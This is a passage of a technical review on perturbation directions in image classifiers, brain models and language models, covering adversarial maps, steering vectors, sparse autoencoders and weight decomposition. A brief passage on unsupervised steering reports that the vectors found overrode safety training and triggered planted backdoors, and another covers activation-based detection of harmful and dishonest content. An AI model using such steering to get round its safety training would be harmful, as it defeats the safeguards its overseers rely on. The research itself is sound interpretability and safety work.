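Suppose the gradient is 3 along one direction and 1 along another, and a unit step along the first moves the hidden activations by 10 units, while one along the second moves them by 1. With $\lambda=\lambda'=1$, the perturbation goes about 17 times as far along the second direction, although the score is three times as sensitive to the first. The penalty is computed from the original network, but it shrinks the perturbation along some of the directions to which that network is most sensitive. Like Golland's method, the approach favors changes that affect the decision with little other movement.

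Elliott and colleagues turned a perturbation into a map of important regions by measuring its size at each pixel and blurring the result. They then drew a box around the largest highlighted region in ImageNet pictures. The box missed the object in 46% of pictures without the penalty and 43% with it. Multiplying the map by the input gradient lowered the miss rate to 41%, compared with 44% for the best of ten other methods. These differences are small, and Elliott and colleagues seem to have used half of the same pictures to choose which layers to penalise.

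A map also scores well on a box test if it lies on the object, whether or not the network uses the object. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would score badly. The deletion test avoids this problem by turning the most highlighted pixels grey and measuring how fast the class score falls. The average class score during deletion, where lower is better, was 0.07 with the penalty, 0.10 without it and 0.09 for the best other method. Elliott and colleagues also replaced the weights of the later layers with untrained ones. The highlighted regions then spread from the object to other objects and textured areas, so the maps depend on what the network has learned.

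Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, limit the loss of image quality using SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look that does not depend on the classifier. They find that the perturbations change the regions that contribute to the classification. SSIM itself may produce some of this match, because it penalises noise less in textured areas than in smooth ones, and objects often have more texture than their backgrounds. Applying the same limit to an untrained network would show how much of the pattern is due to SSIM.

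### Perturbations made by an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, give up invisibility. They alter the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, instead of altering pixels. In the most successful version, the generator produces a square patch covering a sixteenth of the photograph. The perturbation $\delta$ to its activations solves

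$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[L\big(A(x,\delta,t,l),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big],$$

where $A$ inserts the patch into photograph $x$ at location $l$ after a random transformation $t$, such as a change of angle. The term $L_{\text{reg}}$ discourages fine, noisy patterns. Because the patch has to work in many photographs and positions, it cannot depend on the exact pixels of one image.

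The generator can only make patches with patterns similar to those it learned from photographs, so it would miss a feature that looks like noise. A person might also see a familiar object in a patch that works for a different reason, such as a faint texture.

To rule this out, Casper and colleagues test each interpretation without the generator. A patch that made a ResNet50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. They guessed that coloured balls near a bee lead the network to classify the image as a fly, so they pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence. Neither the bee nor the traffic light came from the generator, so the result is evidence about the original network.

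The association also depends on the rest of the picture. Patches designed to turn traffic lights into flies looked different from those for turning bees into flies. Similarly, Casper and colleagues found patches that made the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one. Maximising the "African elephant" score without regard to the original picture did not suggest useful objects to paste.

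The evidence that the method is generally useful is weaker. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects for most of these attacks and showed the six most successful of 50 photographs. They call the evaluation a proof of concept. A comparison with randomly chosen objects would show how much the patches helped, since some objects might change the label by covering the bee or by looking unusual beside it.

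### Concepts inside a perturbation

A perturbation may be easier to interpret after the network has processed it. Mikriukov and colleagues compute the change that a perturbation $\delta$ causes in the activations of layer $L$:

$$\tilde\delta=f_{\to L}(x+\delta)-f_{\to L}(x).$$

Researchers attacked photographs from eight ImageNet classes, such as "taxi", "zebra" and "banana", with each of the other classes as the target. The attacks included the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the patch attack, which adds a visible patch. The researchers then looked for common directions, which they call concepts, among the changes the attacks caused inside the network. The table gives the share of principal components needed to hold half the variance of the changes in a late layer.

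| Network | Channels in the layer | Projected gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| MobileNet | 960 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| VGG-11 | 512 | 8.6% | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 512 | 8.9% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.1% |

The changes are highly concentrated, since explaining half the variance would take half the components if the variance were equal in all directions. But the percentages exaggerate the differences between networks, because the layers differ in width. For projected gradient descent, 2.7% of ResNet50's channels is about 55 components, and 11.5% of ResNet18's is about 59. The low figures for patches are unsurprising, because Mikriukov and colleagues added ready-made "banana" patches to every photograph.

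The activations of ordinary images are also concentrated in a few directions, as Richter and colleagues found when they projected hidden layers onto principal components. Concentration alone therefore does not show that adversarial directions are specific to attacks. Comparing adversarial changes in activations with differences between pairs of clean images would show whether the adversarial changes use fewer directions.

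Mikriukov and colleagues also split the changes into three non-negative components and moved the activations along one component at a time. One or two of the three were usually enough to lower the confidence in the original class and raise it in the target class, though more slowly than the whole perturbation did. Another component often supported the original class, which Mikriukov and colleagues suggest may be because their method discards the negative part of each change.

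The components were similar for different attacks on the same pair of classes. Among attacks aimed at "taxi", many were similar even when the original pictures showed animals or fruit. This suggests that the directions belong to the target class, but much of that follows from the structure of a classifier, because the final layers give "taxi" a high score for activations along certain directions. Any successful attack aimed at "taxi" therefore has to push activations in those directions. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that concepts found this way are not always meaningful to people.

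### Comparing networks by their sensitivity

Sensitive directions can be useful for comparing networks even if nobody can name the features behind them. Two networks can have similar activations for a set of photographs and still respond differently to small changes. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, look for the pair of small changes to an image that best separates a group of networks. If $J_n$ is the Jacobian of network $n$'s activations, its sensitivity to a change $u$ is $d_n(u)=\|J_nu\|_2$. The principal distortions are the pair that solves

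$$\max_{u,v}\ \operatorname{Var}_n\left[\log\frac{d_n(u)}{d_n(v)}\right].$$

If every network is twice as sensitive to $u$ as to $v$, the variance is zero and the pair does not distinguish the networks. The ratio also removes differences in overall scale.

Feather and colleagues compared layers of AlexNet and ResNet50 and found that AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast parts of a picture, while ResNet50 was more sensitive to changes in smooth parts. The method looks for whatever best separates the networks, so it is guaranteed to find some separation. The more informative findings are that the layers divided by architecture across 100 photographs and that the result held for three new copies of each network trained from different starting weights.

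Adversarial training changed this division, but training on images with altered textures did not. Most layers in ordinary networks were more sensitive to unstructured noise, while most layers in adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges. The two architectures no longer formed separate groups. This supports the view that readable pictures from an adversarially trained network reflect a real change in what the network responds to.

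Principal distortions are different for each image. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, instead average sensitivity over a dataset, as the average gradient outer product does, but within a chosen subspace. If the columns of $P$ are $k$ perpendicular unit directions, the expected pullback metric is

$$G_P=\mathbb{E}_x\big[(J(x)P)^\top(J(x)P)\big].$$

For a small step with coordinates $z$ in the subspace, $z^\top G_P\,z$ is the average squared change in the layer's activations. To compare two layers, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani add a small multiple of the identity to each matrix, giving $A$ and $B$, and calculate

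$$\text{similarity}=\exp\left(-\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(\log\lambda_i)^2}\right),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A^{-1}B$. If one layer's squared sensitivity is twice the other's in every direction, the similarity is 0.5.

One test of the measure used small convolutional networks trained from different starting weights. The task was to match each of eight layers in one network to the corresponding layer in another. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), an established method, measures how similarly two layers arrange the same images in activation space.

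| Method | Accuracy with 16 directions | Accuracy with 768 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, principal components | 77.5% | 93.8% |
| Sensitivity, random directions | 71.7% | 85.1% |
| Sensitivity without overall scale, principal components | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Sensitivity without overall scale, random directions | 49.2% | 55.7% |
| CKA (uses activations, not directions) | 94.4% | 94.4% |

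The principal components determine only where to measure sensitivity, so they are not an alternative to adversarial directions. They work better than random directions, which means that a layer's response to common kinds of variation identifies it better than its response to random patterns. Much of the success comes from how strongly each layer amplifies changes overall, since the best accuracy falls by nearly 16 points without that information. The method does not beat CKA, and Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani present the test as a sanity check.

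The measure is more useful for showing how networks differ. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani subtracted the average metric of one group of networks from that of another and used the leading eigenvectors to construct small, smooth deformations of images. On new images, these deformations separated ordinary networks from three kinds of adversarially trained ones, with scores of 0.99 to 1.22. Networks trained with two of the adversarial methods differed much less from each other, with a score of 0.28. Comparing ResNet-18 with small vision transformers, they found that deformations constructed this way scored 1.10, while the deformations both groups were most sensitive to scored only 0.31. The directions each network is most sensitive to may therefore be poor at showing how two networks differ.

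### Comparing networks with brains

The same approach works for brain recordings if the experimenter can vary the stimulus systematically. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used recordings from the visual cortex of mice shown striped patterns that varied in orientation, stripe width and position. They estimated how the average response changed with each property and divided the change by the noise in the responses, much as the best linear classifier divides class differences by variance.

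Comparing a brain area's sensitivity with recordings from other mice identified the area correctly 45.8% of the time, compared with 28.8% for CKA and 16.7% by chance. Without the correction for noise, accuracy was only 22.2%, so the sensitivity of the average response was not enough. CKA was slightly better at identifying the depth of a recording within one area, with 48.3% accuracy against 46.6%.

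*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* studies models that predict human brain activity from photographs. Each model consists of a trained image network and a linear readout fitted to brain scans of four people. The models were about equally accurate at predicting activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, but they differed greatly in how easily a small perturbation changed their predictions.

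The paper next tested whether the models share their sensitive directions. A perturbation that strongly changed one ordinary model's prediction had little effect on the others, and the leading directions of different models were nearly perpendicular. The directions overlapped more among models based on adversarially trained networks. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the adversarially trained networks were all ResNet-50s, while the ordinary ones had many architectures. Comparing the adversarially trained networks with several ordinary ResNet-50s would show how much of the overlap comes from adversarial training.

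In a further experiment, the paper increased the size of each perturbation until it had a fixed effect on the model's own prediction. For adversarially trained models, perturbations aimed at the face region made pictures look either more or less like faces. Perturbations meant to increase activity in the scene region turned people into parts of the background. For ordinary models, very small perturbations were enough to produce the fixed effect, and the pictures looked unchanged.

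These changes fit what neuroscientists know about the regions, but they do not show that the models and the brain have the same sensitive directions. The study included no new brain recordings, and adversarially trained models needed larger perturbations, which are easier to see. Random noise of the same size transferred less well between models, so size alone does not explain the result. Enlarging the ordinary models' perturbations to the same size would be a stricter control. Scanning people while they look at the altered pictures would test the predictions directly.

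## Perturbation directions inside language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can brighten a pixel by a thousandth, but no token lies a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so even the smallest edit to a text changes a whole token. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector of activations, which can change by any amount. Researchers therefore perturb the activations at one layer,

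$$h\to h+\alpha d ,$$

where $h$ is the original vector, $d$ is a direction of length one and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. They usually do this in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its result. The output is a probability for each possible next token. A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities before and after the push, which is zero if they are the same.

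The coordinates of the activation vector take the place of pixels, and the principal components are computed from activations collected over many texts. As in the hidden layers of image classifiers, training can give large variance to a pattern that the model uses, but the directions with the most variance may still not be the ones that most affect the model's output.

### Concept vectors from a separate predictor

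Steering a language model means adding the same vector to its activations throughout a reply, which can change what it writes, for example by making it answer in verse. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use gradients to choose the vector. They collect a layer's activations on texts with and without a concept, then train a predictor to tell them apart. The predictor is a recursive feature machine, the kernel method that Radhakrishnan and colleagues had applied to faces. The top eigenvector of the predictor's average gradient outer product becomes the concept vector for that layer.

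These are gradients of the predictor. The calculation contains no derivative of the language model's next-token probabilities, so the concept vector is an adversarial direction for the predictor. Steering experiments can test whether it also changes the language model's output.

For a linear predictor, this eigenvector is the weight vector, the direction a linear probe would use. Comparing the method with linear probes therefore shows what the nonlinear predictor adds. Comparing it with principal components can't show this because the predictor, unlike principal components, also learns from labels.

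The table gives scores for detecting three kinds of content from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using the best single layer. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, is high only if a detector finds most of the target texts and raises few false alarms. LAT is an earlier method based on principal components.

| Method | Harmful (AgentHarm) | Toxic (ToxicChat) | Dishonest (TruthGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
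| Recursive feature machine | 0.850 | 0.686 | 0.909 |
| Linear regression | 0.669 | 0.734 | 0.907 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.683 | 0.907 |
| LAT | 0.595 | 0.324 | 0.884 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |

The recursive feature machine beats LAT on all three datasets, but linear regression beats the recursive feature machine on toxic content and nearly matches it on dishonest content. The recursive feature machine's advantage over LAT's principal components probably comes more from learning from labels than from using gradients.

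Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared five ways of extracting concept vectors: principal components, the difference between class means, linear regression, logistic regression and the recursive feature machine. In one steering test, they asked two models to repeat a Python program and added a vector meant to make them write it in JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results. The recursive feature machine did best, followed by linear and logistic regression, while principal components produced no valid translations. To check the ratings, they ran 15 programs with top scores, and 14 worked. All the methods succeeded at translating between human languages, with similar ratings. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses the same five methods.

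Surprisingly, a direction that detects a concept also steers towards it. In the two-pixel example from the linear theory, the shift that carries one class onto the other is the difference between the class means, which is 62 degrees from the best detector's weights. This suggests that the difference in means should steer best, but it did worse than the regression methods at translating programs. One possible explanation is that the later layers respond to activations much as a good detector does, so the smallest push that changes the output is along the detector's weights. Comparing the concept vectors with the language model's gradients would test this. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave the link between detection and steering an open question. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* lists adapting the steering to specific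 inputs as a next step.

Principal components also did worse than most baselines at steering and concept detection in broader recent benchmarks, according to the survey by Barez and colleagues. The survey gives two reasons. Much of the relevant information depends on context, which overall variance cannot capture, and real features overlap, while principal components must be perpendicular. Principal components do better on some localisation tasks, which involve finding where a model represents a particular variable. There, they can outperform sparse autoencoders, a popular method for finding features without labels, but they still generally do worse than simple methods that use labels.

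These results are compatible with Richter and colleagues' finding that projecting an image classifier's hidden layers onto their leading principal components preserves its accuracy. A few hundred components can together retain nearly everything a network uses, even if no single component matches a concept.

### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of just a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction represents one feature. If so, a push along it should change the output more than a push in a random direction, and in early experiments it did. But those experiments used random directions equally likely to point anywhere, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

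Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a fairer baseline. They drew two random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between them as the direction. For small pushes, one can calculate how this changes the expected effect. If $F$ is the matrix that describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to each direction, $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $n$ is the number of dimensions, then

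$$\text{KL}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,d^\top F d,\qquad
\mathbb{E}_{\text{uniform}}[d^\top F d]=\frac{\operatorname{tr}F}{n},\qquad
\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[d^\top F d]\approx\frac{\operatorname{tr}(FC)}{\operatorname{tr}C},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose that 10 of 100 directions have a variance of 10 and a sensitivity of 1, while the other 90 have a variance of 1 and no effect. The average is 0.10 for uniform directions and 0.53 for matched ones. An autoencoder direction could then have five times the effect of a uniform random direction and still do no better than a random mixture of ordinary variation.

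Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT2-small at about two million tokens. The matched directions changed the output more than the uniform ones, so this model is on average more sensitive in directions where its activations vary more. By contrast, Fawzi and colleagues found that differences between CIFAR-10 images, measured in pixels, had a smaller share of their length than expected by chance in the directions where the decision boundary curved most.

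All autoencoder directions had more effect than uniform random directions. Compared with matched directions, some had more effect and others less. Directions had larger effects when the autoencoder used fewer of them per activation. Training an autoencoder to preserve the model's output, instead of only the activations, did not increase the effect of its directions. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that this training spreads the directions more evenly through the space, which would make them more like uniform random ones.

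The new baseline also helped to explain why replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it changes the output much more than a uniform random push of the same length does. At layer 6, pushes in matched directions had nearly the same effect as the reconstruction, though the agreement varied between layers.

In an earlier experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel pushed one activation, $h$, towards another, $h'$, which seemed to have a particularly strong effect. But moving along $h'-h$ subtracts the original activation as well as adding the new one. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, the effect was smaller, and real activations had almost the same effect as matched random ones.

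Covariance only partly explains the model's response. As a perturbation grows, the output barely changes at first (a plateau), then changes quickly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from autoencoder features lacked the plateaus that surround real ones, even when they imitated some of the features' statistical and geometric properties. The gradient is close to zero on a plateau, so it can fail to reveal a direction that matters for larger perturbations.

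### Combining variance with effect

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, choose directions using both variance and effect. At each layer, they compute the principal components of the activations, discard those with almost no variance and rescale the rest to equal variance. They then take the singular vectors of the Jacobian to the next layer, discard directions with almost no effect on it, and scale the others by their singular values. If $J$ is the Jacobian before rescaling, the method ranks directions by the eigenvalues of

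$$C^{1/2}\,\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\,C^{1/2}.$$

A direction ranks high only if the activations vary along it and the next layer responds to it.

The method worked best in small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. These networks were only 46.6% to 48.4% accurate, not far above the 41% of logistic regression on pixels. Bushnaq and colleagues tested how many connections between directions in neighbouring layers they could remove while keeping accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In every layer of all five networks, the new basis needed fewer connections than principal components did.

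At every layer, including the input pixels, one direction accounted for most of the separation between animals and vehicles, whereas principal components spread it over several directions. In the final layer, position along this direction ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the network's full output. Setting each image's position along the direction to the average for its true group (animal or vehicle) raised ten-class accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Because this change gives the network part of the answer, the rise in accuracy shows only that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

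The new basis had mixed results on transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In the middle layer of five networks, Bushnaq and colleagues counted around 14 irrelevant directions among the principal components, but only three in the new basis. These networks solve the task with waves of different frequencies, and the new directions did not consistently isolate single frequencies better than the principal components did.

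In GPT2-small, the method did not make the features easier to interpret. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but principal components gave very similar results, and most of the other directions Bushnaq and colleagues examined had no clear meaning. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections while increasing the loss by less than 0.1, and the method's basis had a slight and noisy advantage.

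They attribute the failure to the method's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models store features in superposition, no basis can give each feature its own direction, even one that accounts perfectly for variance and effect. The failure is consistent with superposition but doesn't establish it, since averaging the Jacobian over many texts could also hide features that matter only in a few contexts.

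### Steering vectors chosen for their effect

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, look for influential directions without labels or a chosen concept. They add a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ at an early layer and train it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\max_{\|\theta\|_2=R}\ \sum_t \big\|h_t^{\text{late}}(\theta)-h_t^{\text{late}}(0)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

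where $t$ runs over the tokens. For small $R$, the solution is the top singular vector of the stacked Jacobians between the two layers, as in Khrulkov and Oseledets's attack on hidden layers of image classifiers. Larger values of $R$ can take the search past a plateau.

From a single prompt, the method found vectors that overrode a model's safety training, triggered planted backdoor behaviour and brought out hidden capabilities. Random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the reply, if they changed it at all. A researcher has to read the model's output to learn what a vector means, because the search does not show this.

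The linear version works nearly as well with a fraction of the computation. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) uses the singular vectors directly. Its results were close to those of Mack and Turner's method on scores for the first token of the reply, but the older method did modestly better when the model wrote whole replies. Both steered more strongly than contrastive activation addition, which uses the difference between activations for contrasting prompts. Much of what the nonlinear search finds is therefore already present in the model's local sensitivity, though the linear method works most easily on prompts that present a clear choice, such as whether to refuse.

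A researcher who extended Mack and Turner's method later found many perpendicular vectors that produced very similar behaviour in one model. These vectors need not represent different features, because each could contain part of one shared direction, as with adversarial directions in images. If the shared direction is an equal mix of these vectors and nothing else, their average points along it, so adding the average at a suitable length should produce the behaviour more efficiently than any single vector.

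Another proposal is that the layers between the two chosen points turn perpendicular changes into nearly parallel ones. Comparing the changes at the later layer would test this, but finding them nearly parallel would not rule out a shared direction. Even a linear map can have this effect if it amplifies one direction far more than all the others. Testing the average of the vectors is more informative, because the average could fail to produce the behaviour if the vectors reach it by separate nonlinear routes.

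### Worst-case removal of weights

Worst-case perturbations have a different use in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of pieces,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top ,$$

where each piece responds to one input direction $v_c$ and writes along one output direction $u_c$. Training looks for pieces of which only a few are necessary for any given input. If the rest really are unnecessary, removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged.

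An earlier version of the method tested the removal of random combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces. The new one searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage, then adjusts the pieces to reduce that damage, much as adversarial training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on perturbed images. For example, suppose there are 100 such pieces, and removing any one of them shifts the output by 0.1, upwards for half of them and downwards for the other half. Removing all 100 has no effect, and removing a random half typically shifts the output by about 0.5. Removing only the 50 that shift it upwards, a combination the new search is designed to find, changes it by 5. Random tests would miss most of this error because the upward and downward shifts largely cancel.

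The adversarial search therefore checks whether a proposed explanation is complete, and its perturbations are not themselves candidate features. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features from transcoders, which replace parts of a network with simpler sparse functions, and were less likely to split one feature into several. The researchers also used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emotions, which is more direct evidence that they had identified weights the model uses for that task.
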